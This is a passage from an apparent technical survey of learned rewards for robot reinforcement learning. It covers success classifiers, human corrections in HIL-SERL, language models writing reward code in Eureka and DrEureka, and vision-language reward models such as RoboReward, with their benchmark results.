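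For each task, people sketched between 585 and 1,201 attempts, each up to 20 seconds long. The model then scored about 190 hours of stored recordings, and policies learned from them without further use of the robot. In the easiest of three test conditions, the robot lifted a green object in 80% of trials and stacked it on a red one in 60%. It also lifted a cloth in 74% of trials. When the two policies for the green object learned only from attempts at their own task, both scored 0% in that condition.

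This seems to contradict MT-Opt, where sharing everything did harm. One likely reason is that Cabi and colleagues drew a quarter of every batch from the target task. Kalashnikov and colleagues based one of their comparisons on this earlier system but left out this balancing, so the 21% result is not a fair test of the earlier system.

The first policies often exploited "delusions", Cabi and colleagues' term for high scores that the reward model gave to unwanted behaviour. A person then drew progress curves for some of those attempts, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy. Each task usually needed two or three rounds of this. The method doesn't suit every task, because progress curves are hard to draw for walking, which repeats the same movements, and for tasks where the right speed matters.

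### Counting the steps left

A recording of a successful attempt already contains a measure of progress, the number of steps until it ends. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, used this to obtain both a reward and a success detector without extra labels. The project, carried out at Google DeepMind, finished in April 2024. They started with a vision-language model and trained it on human demonstrations to predict the next action and the number of steps left to the goal. Let d(o, g) be the expected number of steps from image o to goal g. Then

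r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

success if d(o, g) ≤ s

where s is a very small number of steps. If the prediction falls from 40 steps to 38, the robot earns 2. If it then drops the object and the prediction jumps to 60, it loses 22. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this success test much more reliable than training the same model to give a yes-or-no answer.

In one simulated attempt to put a peg into a socket, the prediction rose when the robot dropped the peg and stayed high when the robot picked it up at an angle that wouldn't fit. The prediction fell when the robot dropped the peg again, because the robot could now pick it up properly. A hand-written reward would probably have penalised the second drop.

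The formula resembles the addition that leaves the best policy unchanged, with −d as the potential Φ. The resemblance isn't exact, because the training discounts later rewards by γ = 0.9. The reward can be split into two parts:

r = −(1 − γ) · d(oₜ₊₁, g) + [γΦ(oₜ₊₁) − Φ(oₜ)]

The part in square brackets is the addition. The other part subtracts a tenth of the predicted number of remaining steps from the reward at every step, so the robot earns more reward by getting close to the goal quickly. Since d reflects how long the demonstrators took, the reward is also higher in situations that people handled well.

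The robots then practised with a frozen copy of the model as the reward and success detector. On a real task of pushing one block to another, success rose from about 62–63% after imitation alone to 87–88%, with only about 3% more attempts. One person supervised three or four robots for about 20 hours and gave no labels, only fetching fallen blocks and shuffling the table every few minutes. A policy that imitated a fifth of the demonstrations and then practised did far better than one that imitated four fifths without practising.

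The team next replaced the blocks with a toy banana, which tends to spin when pushed off-centre and did not appear in the demonstrations. In about eight hours on two robots, success rose from 63% to 85%. For this task, c was one sentence and a supervisor's working day. The work shared across tasks was collecting many demonstrations and pretraining the vision-language model on web data. In simulation, reward models with the same design that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones hardly improved the policy when demonstrations were scarce.

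A frozen reward still has the weakness that VICE was meant to correct. Ghasemipour and colleagues saw success rates peak and then fall as practice continued, and they suggest that the policy was over-optimising the reward. The model also has difficulty judging kinds of failure that are missing from the demonstrations, a problem that later reward models trained on many laboratories' robots are meant to reduce. And the model can't reward what the cameras don't show. In the peg task, no camera showed whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the team added a small bonus based on the simulator's success test.

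### Ninety-six robots and human labels

Some of the largest recent systems still rely on people to judge success. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 two-armed robots practised tasks such as folding a shirt or packing a phone and its accessories into a box. Operators reset the scene after each attempt and recorded whether it succeeded. The policy imitated only successful attempts, concentrating on the parts that most resembled the moments just before recent failures. With 16 robots on the packing task, this selection raised success from 64.2% to 86.7%. With 96 robots, success reached 98.3%, up from 79.2% before practice. On robots that had contributed no training data, success across five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%, with 120 trials per task.

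An operator has to reset the scene anyway and can record the outcome with little extra effort, so a learned detector would save little work unless the robots could also reset the scene themselves. False positives would be a smaller problem here than in MT-Opt's rare tasks, because most attempts succeed. At the packing policy's initial success rate of 79.2%, if the detector had the same error rates as in MT-Opt's bottle task, only about three in every thousand attempts it accepted would be failures.

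## A success classifier for precise assembly: HIL-SERL

Inserting a memory card into a computer takes far more precision than dropping a carrot on a plate, but the scene is small and looks almost the same in every attempt, so a classifier can more easily learn what success looks like. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained 12 policies for assembly and other difficult manipulation tasks on real robot arms. For 11 of them, the reward came from a small classifier trained only for that task.

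In HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning), a person watches the robot practise and takes over the arm when the policy goes wrong. Its predecessor, the software package *SERL* (2024), combined learned rewards with automatic resets. It learned to insert a circuit board, route a cable and move objects in 25 to 50 minutes per policy, using demonstrations but no human corrections during practice.

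### From cameras to practice

The team first chooses the cameras. Wrist cameras help the policy handle targets in different places, and side cameras cover whatever the wrist cameras can't capture. The software crops each image to the relevant area and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels. The classifier sometimes uses different views from the policy. When the robot plugs in a USB connector, for instance, the policy uses two wrist cameras and a side camera, but the classifier uses only the side camera.

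A person then steers the arm through the task with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for moving in three dimensions, and presses its button when the task is done. Images recorded at those moments are labeled as successes and all others as failures. Luo and colleagues typically collect 200 successes and 1,000 failures this way. This takes about ten runs of ten seconds each, or five minutes including overhead.

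The classifier is ResNet-10, a small image network pretrained on everyday photographs, with two new layers on top. After 100 training iterations, its accuracy on a separate set of images ranged from 95% to 99% across the tasks.

Next, the person records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task, and the robot starts practising. The learning algorithm draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and half from the practice data. When the person takes over to correct the robot, the algorithm adds the corrected steps to both sets of data, but it adds the policy's own steps only to the practice data. Corrections become less frequent as the policy improves.

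Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task for the robot. Doing so makes the algorithm overestimate how promising the earlier states are, because the person can succeed from them but the policy can't yet. Short, specific corrections worked better.

### Which parts of the objective are learned

The classifier gives a reward of 1 when it judges the task done and 0 otherwise. People still set everything else by hand:

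| What has to be decided | How HIL-SERL decides it |
|---|---|
| Whether the task is done | learned classifier, except in the Jenga task |
| Gripper use | small penalty for gripper actions in tasks that involve grasping |
| Value of finishing quickly | discount factor γ between 0.96 and 0.985 per step |
| Length of an attempt | limit of 2 to 20 seconds, depending on the task |
| Return to the start | scripted motion or a person |
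| Contact force | in most tasks, a cap on how far the target position can be from the hand |
| Order of stages in a long assembly | scripted motions between separately trained policies |

The discount factor strongly favors finishing quickly, even though the classifier does not measure speed. The robot acts ten times a second, and the memory-card task uses γ = 0.97, so success after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.97⁴⁸ = 0.23, and success after 8.3 seconds only 0.08.

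In the Jenga task, the robot used a whip to knock one block out of a tower without toppling it. The reward came from a person who judged every attempt, not from a classifier. The robot recorded 10,000 steps in attempts of 20 steps each, which implies about 500 judgments.

### Results

Each of the 12 policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials. The table compares them with imitation learning. For ten of the policies, the comparison used HG-DAgger, in which a person also takes over when the robot errs, but the policy only imitates the person and receives no reward. HG-DAgger had the same number of attempts as HIL-SERL and roughly the same number of corrections.

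| Task | Classifier accuracy | Training (hours) | Success with imitation | Seconds per success: imitation | Seconds per success: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert memory card | 97% | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Install solid-state drive | 95% | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Pick up and plug in USB connector | 96% | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clip cable in place | 97% | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
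| Shelf, first side panel | 97% | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side panel | 97% | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 95% | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit car dashboard part | 98% | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Hand object to other arm | 99% | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit timing belt | 96% | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip out Jenga block | none | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
| Flip object in a pan | 97% | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

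A policy with a true success rate of 97% would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, so these results don't establish perfect reliability. But HIL-SERL clearly outperformed imitation, which averaged 49.7%. It was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 9.6 for imitation, which cannot improve on a slow demonstration. The comparison is less direct for the Jenga and pan tasks, where corrections are impractical, so the imitation policies learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively.

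The robot also assembled the complete shelf in ten out of ten trials, with up to two attempts allowed at each stage. The imitation policies succeeded in one out of ten trials.

The 12 policies took almost 24 hours to train, with a person present to correct most of them. Collecting images for the 11 classifiers, at five minutes each, would have taken less than an hour. In the earlier formula, c is therefore mostly the time people spend supervising practice, and S is close to zero because each task starts from scratch. Luo and colleagues suggest reducing c by using many tasks to pretrain the network that estimates future reward.

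### The reward and the corrections

Luo and colleagues tested three of the tasks with parts of the method removed:

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard part | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only, no human data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier and 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Human data only, no reward | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The result in the first row is expected with a sparse reward. Demonstrations were enough for flipping, but not for the two assembly tasks, even with about ten times the usual number. In the assembly tasks, the policy needed to learn to recover from its own mistakes, such as catching a card on the edge of the slot. Corrections start in these states, which successful demonstrations never visit, and lead towards a reward.

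Imitating human corrections without a reward was not enough either, and the resulting policies succeeded less than half the time in the two assembly tasks. Corrections can be slow or inconsistent, and a policy that only imitates copies them whether or not they helped. With a reward, the algorithm can learn from the outcome of each attempt, including attempts where nobody intervened.

These comparisons don't show how much the quality of the classifier matters, because every version that used a reward used the same classifier. To measure that, the team would have needed to train the same policies with a person judging every attempt. The final success rates do limit how much harm classifier errors could have done.

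HIL-SERL's results seem to conflict with those of Singh and colleagues, whose frozen classifier led to 0% success on all three of their real tasks. HIL-SERL's classifiers normally stay fixed during practice too, but several differences probably explain why they worked. People deliberately collected failures close to success, and the hand started within a few centimetres of its usual position, so the failures covered much more of what the robot could reach. Demonstrations and corrections also guided the policy towards real successes early on. Singh and colleagues' robot had no such guidance, so the first reward it found could easily be a false positive.

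### How people dealt with false positives

An accuracy of 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that rejected every image would be right 83% of the time on a set of 200 successes and 1,000 failures. The classifier also checks every step, so it has up to 100 chances to make a mistake in each attempt to insert the memory card. If it wrongly accepted 3% of failed images at random, about 95% of full-length failed attempts would earn a reward. A policy could hardly have learned the task from those rewards, so the actual errors were probably concentrated around the moment of success, or were mostly successes that the classifier rejected.

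Luo and colleagues report only overall accuracy, without separating false positives from false negatives. Where a classifier made mistakes, or seemed likely to, they manually recorded more examples of that situation and added them to the training data. The project's set-up guide, *franka walkthrough*, recommends collecting two to three times as many failures as successes to prevent false positives. For the memory card, it suggests trying to insert the card in the wrong place, pushing it only halfway in, and holding it right next to the slot.

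This depends on people anticipating the likely mistakes or noticing them during practice. VICE-RAQ's active queries make the search for mistakes more systematic by showing a person the image with the highest score. HIL-SERL has no such step, but the person supervising the robot has a good chance of noticing when it gets a reward with the card beside the slot.

### Later versions of the recipe

Training a success classifier for each task is now a routine step in open-source robot software. Hugging Face's *HIL-SERL Real Robot Training Workflow Guide* covers the whole procedure, and RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)* has users collect separate data for the demonstrations and the reward model.

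*PAKT* keeps the classifier and changes how people correct the robot. The person pushes the arm instead of using a SpaceMouse, and the software limits the motion to what the policy could reproduce. On four assembly tasks, this change and a better motion controller together reduced corrections by 62% to 86% and time per success by 23% to 48% compared with HIL-SERL. Most of the gain in speed came from the controller. With the same controller in both conditions, guiding the arm by hand still reduced corrections by 34% to 64%. Only one trained operator took part, and only the memory-card task had several training runs.

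*ConRFT* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used the same recipe to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. After imitating 20 to 30 demonstrations per task, the model succeeded in 39.4% of trials on average across eight tasks. After 15 to 90 minutes of practice per task, including human corrections, this rose to 96.3%. HG-DAgger reached 65% with the same number of practice attempts. Each figure is based on only 20 trials per task, but the difference is large.

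A fixed classifier can fail when the scene changes. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed the scene twice while one robot learned to push a piece of candy, and twice while another learned to stow a medicine box. They compared each classifier's output with a person's confirmations of success, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%. The fixed classifier fell to about 46% on the first task and 40% on the second. A classifier that kept learning recovered to about 96% and 91%.

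EvoHIL updates the classifier using confirmations that the person already gives during practice. It labels confirmed images as successes and provisionally labels all others as failures, much as VICE does. It never uses the classifier's own judgments as success labels, so false positives aren't fed back into training as successes. A new version is introduced only if it scores above 92% on held-out images, and it is phased in gradually. The robot receives a reward only if the classifier's score exceeds 0.95 in two consecutive frames or the person confirms the success directly.

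These percentages probably make the updated classifier look somewhat better than it is, because the test uses the same kind of labels as its training and counts a success as a failure if the person didn't confirm it. The robot's performance on the tasks is a better test. Under a substantial lighting change, the full system pushed the candy correctly in 93% of trials and stowed the box in 73%, compared with 70% and 47% without classifier updates.

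HIL-SERL reached only 20% and 15% under the same lighting, but its classifier is not the only reason. A finished policy no longer uses the classifier, and the policy's own image processing can fail when the light changes. EvoHIL also trained its policy on recordings with artificially altered lighting, which HIL-SERL did not have.

Even with a perfect classifier, the reward is sparse, which slows learning. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the potential-based term described earlier to the success reward, using a learned progress score as the potential. The progress model learned partly from recordings of robots stalling, dropping things or recovering, so that its score would fall when a robot lost progress. After 30 minutes of training with SERL on three precise insertion tasks, the average success rate was 60.0% with the progress score and 23.3% without it. The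 progress model had already learned from about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and videos of people, and it also needed some examples of each new task. The method therefore speeds up practice but requires a much larger S than HIL-SERL, whose classifier needs only a small pretrained image network and five minutes of new images.

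## Letting a language model write the reward: Eureka

A success classifier replaces the written reward with a neural network. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the reward as program code and has a language model draft, test and revise it, which is usually an engineer's job. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks. If a task already has a simulator and a way to score the result, a person only has to add a short description, such as "To open the cabinet door".

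### How the search works

1. A script copies the part of the simulator's source code that shows which quantities are available, such as the positions of the fingers and the drawer handle. It leaves out any existing reward.
2. GPT-4 receives this code and the task description, and writes 16 reward functions.
3. The system trains a separate policy with each reward and measures how well each policy does the task.
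4. It takes the reward whose policy did best and lists how each of its terms changed during training, along with the task score and the length of the attempts.
5. GPT-4 receives that reward and the list, with some general advice, and writes 16 new versions.

Eureka searches for the reward R that maximises F(π_R), where π_R is the policy trained with R and F is the task score. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times for each task, with five rounds per search and up to 16 training runs per round, so each task took up to 400 training runs. Each search took less than a day on eight A100 graphics cards.

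The advice in step 5 is the same for every task. GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes during training, and shrink any term that is much larger than the others. When the team reported only the task score, without the term-by-term figures, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Revision also helped more than extra first drafts, since two rounds of 16 rewards did better than one round of 32.

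### One round of feedback on a drawer

Suppose GPT-4's first draft for opening a drawer is

reward = exp(−10d) + x

where d is the distance from the hand to the handle and x is how far the drawer is open, both in metres. The attempt succeeds when x exceeds 0.39, which is the threshold in Eureka's own drawer task. The draft and the feedback below are invented:

| Average per step | Start of training | Middle | End |
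|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−10d) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| x | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Task score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hand has learned to stay at the handle but hardly pulls. Opening the drawer by 1 cm earns 0.01 per step, while slipping 2 cm off the handle costs 0.18, so clumsy first attempts at pulling lower the reward. GPT-4 might respond by changing the weights:

reward = 0.2 · exp(−10d) + 10x

Now 1 cm of pulling earns 0.10, and the same slip costs only 0.04.

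In the Eureka experiments, GPT-4 corrected a similar imbalance in a reward written by an expert. With the original reward, two robot hands brought a kettle's spout to a bucket in only 11% of attempts. The feedback showed that the term for the spout averaged 0.03, while the terms for the hands' distances averaged 0.41 and 0.88. GPT-4 multiplied the spout term by five and shrank the other two, and success rose to 91%.

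Some successful rewards look strange. One published drawer reward contains the term exp(20x), which is 1 when the drawer is closed and about 2,400 at the success threshold, while its other two terms never exceed 1. This reward did far better than the expert's, even though the two rewards were negatively correlated.

### The comparison with experts

The 29 tasks covered ten kinds of robot, and 20 of the tasks were for a pair of five-fingered hands. For each task, Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's final reward with the one the benchmark's developers wrote. They trained five new policies with each reward, took each run's best task score across ten checkpoints, and averaged the five scores.

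Eureka matched or beat the expert reward on 24 tasks. This is the 83% for which the paper became known, so although the abstract says Eureka "outperforms" experts on 83% of tasks, the figure appears to include ties. The average improvement was 52%, but on an unusual scale:

normalised score = (Eureka − sparse) / |expert − sparse|

Each term is the task score of policies trained with that reward. The ratio becomes very large when the expert's reward barely beats the sparse one. It reached about 12 for the drawer, so Ma and colleagues limited it to between 0 and 3 before averaging. A 52% improvement on this scale does not mean 52% more successes.

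The benchmark's developers had tuned the training settings together with the expert rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka chose among up to 400 candidates using the same task score that decided the comparison, and nobody ran a similar search for the expert rewards. GPT-4's first drafts were worse on average than the expert rewards, so Eureka's advantage came from the search. As a result, the final rewards may work well only with one learning algorithm and its settings, the problem Booth and colleagues found in rewards that people tune by trial and error.

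In the best-known demonstration, a simulated hand spun a pen between its fingers. Eureka wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations. The team trained a policy with this reward, then continued training it with the same reward on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. This policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row, while policies trained with only one of the two stages did not complete a single cycle. People divided the task into stages and specified the sequence.

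### The search needs a task score

Eureka needs F to choose between candidates, and people write F by hand. For most of the tasks, F is a one-line sparse reward, such as a test of whether two objects are within a few centimetres of each other.

Even a one-line score can be wrong. The instructions for the kettle task are to pour water into the bucket, but the score checks only whether the spout is within 5 cm of the bucket. Holding the kettle there without tilting it counts as a success, so the search does not favor rewards that make the robot pour. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls the inability to define good performance a serious limitation of Eureka.

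Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the score with a person's feedback. GPT-4 wrote one reward at a time for a simulated humanoid that was learning to run, and a person described each result in everyday language. The humanoid first moved in squat jumps, then waddled low to the ground, then hopped on one foot. After four comments, it ran more steadily. Most of the 20 people who watched videos preferred this running to that of the best policy from the ordinary search, although it was slightly slower.

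A success classifier or a vision-language model (VLM) could probably take over part of this job. Policies would have less opportunity to exploit its errors than if it supplied the reward, because it would only rank finished policies and none would train directly on its output. But a search that always picks the highest score still favours false positives. If one policy opens the drawer in 60% of attempts and another blocks the camera so that the classifier wrongly reports success in 90%, GPT-4 will go on to refine the reward that taught the robot to block the camera. A person could catch this by watching a video of the winning policy from each round, or 25 videos per task for a search of Eureka's size.

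In simulation, a classifier is also unnecessary when one line of code can test for success. A classifier would be most useful for results that are hard to express in coordinates, such as a neatly folded towel.

Recent systems are moving in this direction. In *RDA* (2026), a VLM examines the robot's attempts, diagnoses what went wrong and judges which subtasks are complete, whereas Eureka uses only numbers. In the version of Eureka tested in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra builds the evaluator and compares the candidates without a fixed rule, so nobody has to write F. But if the agent misunderstands the task, it may make the same mistake in both the reward and the evaluator, and the scores will then look fine despite the error.

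### The code needs positions

Eureka's rewards, like hand-written ones, also require somebody to supply quantities such as d and x on a real robot, and a classifier can't solve this problem.

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, show what it takes to supply them. In their system, GPT-4 first describes the desired motion by filling in a template, then translates the description into calls to ready-made reward terms. For body height, for instance, the term is

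−w · |h − ψ|

where h is the current height and GPT-4 chooses the target ψ and the weight w. A planner then maximises the total reward directly, without training a policy, so the person sees the result at once and can correct it in conversation. With four instructions, a person got a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk.

The system reliably completed 90% of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which GPT-4 combined ready-made movements. Without the template, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for opening the drawer but left out the term for moving the hand to the handle.

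The system also pushed and grasped objects with a real arm. To locate the objects, Yu and colleagues used an object detector and fitted a box around each one using depth measurements. They located the table with a printed marker. They also added a reward term for steady movement, because the planner found motions that the hardware couldn't perform. A box gives enough information to push an apple, but not to tell whether a cloth is folded. People also had to write the reward terms in advance, along with a template for each type of robot.

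### DrEureka: training in simulation, running on a real robot

A robot can do without measured object positions if it uses the reward only in simulation. In *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a robot hand learned to rotate a cube in simulation, where the reward used the cube's position and speed. The policy received only the hand's current and past joint angles, which the real hand can measure.

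Transfer to a real robot is difficult because a policy can raise its simulated score by straining the motors or relying on details of the simulator. DrEureka therefore prompts GPT-4 to write a reward that also encourages safe, smooth movement. It then varies physical quantities such as friction and mass during training, a technique called domain randomisation. To set the ranges, the system tests how far each quantity can change before an initial policy fails, and GPT-4 sets narrower ranges within those limits.

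The team tested the method on a real Unitree Go1, the same four-legged robot that Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained with 19 reward terms. The target speed was 2 metres per second:

| Reward | Randomisation | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | expert | 1.32 |
| Plain Eureka | none | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | none | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | expert | 1.35 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, average of 16 versions | 1.66 |
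| DrEureka | GPT-4, best of 16 versions | 1.83 |

The request for safe movement seems to have enabled the robot to walk. But GPT-4's reward was no better than the expert's when both used the expert's randomisation, so most of the final lead probably came from GPT-4's choice of randomisation ranges. The comparison somewhat favours DrEureka, because its policy had learned to run at only one speed, while the expert's had learned to run at many. The team had to test all 16 versions on the robot to find the best one.

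DrEureka's reward multiplies just five terms together, so a robot that runs at the right speed with a badly tilted body still earns little. But some of the expertise had moved into the prompt, which specified a body height of 0.34 metres and smooth leg movements within the joint limits. For another task, the prompt even included a suitable weight for motor torque, 0.00001.

On the cube task, the best DrEureka policy turned the cube 9.4 radians in 20 seconds, compared with 3.2 for the expert's policy. The average DrEureka policy turned it 4.7 radians but dropped it more often than the expert's did.

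The third task, balancing on a yoga ball, had no existing reward. The Go1 stayed on the ball for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, where a loose strap limited its movement, and for more than four minutes outdoors. This result is better evidence that the method saves work on new tasks, although people still had to adapt a simulator and describe the task carefully.

### Reward-writing since 2023

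Eureka's results come from a 2023 language model and a very large search. Text2Reward, a system from the same year, also wrote rewards as code and revised them after human feedback. Its rewards matched or beat expert ones on most of 17 tasks, according to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning.

Later work has mainly tried to make the search more efficient. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) found that GPT-4's candidates within a round were often the same reward in different words, such as "forward_velocity_reward" and "velocity_reward", so sixteen training runs may test far fewer than sixteen distinct rewards. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the search as a tree, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses parts of earlier rewards. Both still start from nearly the same prompt as Eureka.

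The test with GPT-6 Astra used two rounds of two candidates, so it trained four policies, while Eureka trained up to 400. The researchers chose four to match the training budget of the methods they were comparing, so the choice isn't evidence that four candidates are enough. Each policy still trained in 4,096 parallel simulations.

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) replaces this training with an agent that rewrites the robot's control code after every attempt. This takes much less compute and time, but the method's best performance is lower on tasks that benefit from long training.

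Coding agents have also taken over more of the engineer's work. Another survey, *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), describes an agent that examines failed attempts in simulation and decides whether to revise the reward or collect more demonstrations. Another agent improves policies for four-legged robots by editing the code, running experiments and reading the logs.

Methods that use newer language models still need positions. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt for a robot-arm task lists the 3D positions of the gripper, the object and the goal, and the distance at which the task counts as done.

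### Are these rewards readable, editable and precise?

To show how readable Eureka's rewards are, Ma and colleagues compare one with an expert's reward for the same task, pushing two blocks to two goals. The expert's reward is full of disabled lines from earlier attempts. Eureka's is short, tidy and easier to read, but it measures the distance from a single object to both goals, which looks like a mistake.

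Comments in the code can mislead too. For a hand that turns an object, GPT-4 added what it called a penalty for large angular velocities:

penalty = exp(−10 · (ω − 5)) if the speed ω is above 5, otherwise 0

The penalty is almost 1 just above the threshold but only 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so it hardly affects a fast-spinning object. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, so there was no reason for the search to reject the formula. Anyone who checks the arithmetic can find this error, but people don't read most of the 400 rewards that the search produces for each task.

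The claim that people can edit the code is better supported. The kettle revision and the conversation about running both started from an existing reward and improved it. During that conversation, GPT-4 dropped an earlier penalty for a low body, and the person noticed and asked GPT-4 to restore it. With a planner, as in Language to Rewards, an edit takes effect immediately, whereas Eureka has to train a new policy after each edit.

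In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues warn that generated code can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour if its variables omit something important. Even a simulator's numbers can be unreliable. In the cube task, the simulated hand sometimes registered extreme rotation speeds, so the DrEureka team set the target at only 0.25 radians per second.

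## One reward model for all tasks: RoboReward and Robometer

Eureka's rewards need somebody to supply positions, and HIL-SERL's classifiers need new pictures for every task. A vision-language model (VLM) that takes a video and an instruction could avoid both. It could score any robot at any task, so a person with a new task would only have to write a sentence such as "put the mug on the coaster". In the earlier formula, c would shrink to the work of writing that sentence, and S would be the work of training the model.

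*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt. According to *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), it treated success detection as a question about images and measured how well the model handled unfamiliar instructions and surroundings.

Some methods use a general VLM without further training. Liang and colleagues tested two of them, TOPReward and GVL, in the Robometer paper. TOPReward asks the VLM whether the video completes the task and uses the log-probability of the answer "true" as the reward. GVL asks the VLM how much progress each frame shows, after shuffling the frames so that it can't just give later ones higher numbers. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues point out that such scores often need rescaling or a threshold before they can serve as rewards. RoboReward and Robometer instead fine-tune a VLM to produce rewards,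 which requires many examples of failure.

### Making failures from successes

Failures are scarce in robot data because most laboratories record demonstrations for policies to imitate. Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot, consists almost entirely of successes. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) turned some of these successes into failures in two ways.

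The first is to keep the video and change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot is a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot, and a partial success if it was to put the pepper on a shelf. One model describes the video, another writes instructions that the video fulfils only partly or not at all, and a final check rejects doubtful cases. The reward model then has to use the instruction, since the same video can deserve different scores.

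The second is to keep the instruction and cut the video short. If the pepper video ends when the gripper closes, it shows an unfinished attempt.

Lee and colleagues added recordings from RoboArena, where people test robot policies and score each attempt. Many of these attempts failed without any editing. Every example received a score from 1 to 5:

| Score | State at the end of the video |
|---|---|
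| 1 | Nothing relevant to the task has changed |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | Right place and intention, but one minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | All requirements are met |

This produced 45,072 training examples. Lee and colleagues used them to fine-tune the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an openly available VLM.

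Neither remedy shows the robot making a mistake. A shortened demonstration never contains a dropped object, and a relabelled one shows a skilled movement towards a different goal. RoboArena includes real mistakes, but only from one type of robot.

### Scores on the benchmark

To compare reward models, Lee and colleagues set aside 2,831 videos with instructions that did not occur in training, and people checked every score. This test set is called RoboRewardBench. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the correct score:

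error = (1/N) · Σ |predicted score − correct score|

A model that is always one level off has an error of 1. The table shows some of the 22 models tested, along with versions of RoboReward 4B trained on less data:

| Model | Error overall | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
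| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboReward 4B without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| RoboReward 4B without any made-up failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Fine-tuning without the made-up failures made the VLM worse, raising its error from 1.032 to 1.450. Fine-tuning with them lowered the error to 0.845. Without them, every Open X-Embodiment video in the training data had a score of 5, so the model probably learned to give high scores to anything that looked similar.

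The made-up failures made almost no difference on RoboArena, the only part of the benchmark with natural failures. They clearly help a model recognise failures of the same made-up kind, but the benchmark can't show whether they also help with real mistakes on other robots. The RoboArena result barely shows in the overall figure, which weights each source collection equally, so RoboArena's 1,000 videos count for only about 5% of it.

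The figures also depend on the details of the test. *Robo2Process* (2026) reports starting errors on RoboArena of 0.996 for the 8B model and 1.089 for the 4B model, while the original paper reports 0.768 and 0.806.

Some newer models have reduced the error considerably. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 0.400 for NVIDIA's Flora, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are also newer, had higher errors of 0.682 and 0.780. Flora's advantage over GPT-6 Astra came from partially completed tasks. In one video, a robot toppled a bottle but did not knock it off the table. Flora gave the correct score of 3, while GPT-6 Astra gave 1.

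A general model's scores can also improve without any training. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ask a model to rate two attempts on a 20-level scale, then average the levels, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model gives level 15 a probability of 60% and level 16 a probability of 40%, the score is 15.4. Attempts that would otherwise tie at 15 can then receive different scores. With several criteria and repeated ratings, the method picked the better attempt in 87.4% of pairs from RoboRewardBench.

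### From 5% to 50% on a real arm

Lee and colleagues then used the 8B model to train a real WidowX arm on two tasks, with a reward only at the end of each attempt. The arm already had a general policy that turns random noise into actions. The learning algorithm, DSRL, leaves that policy unchanged and learns which noise leads to good actions. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
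|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
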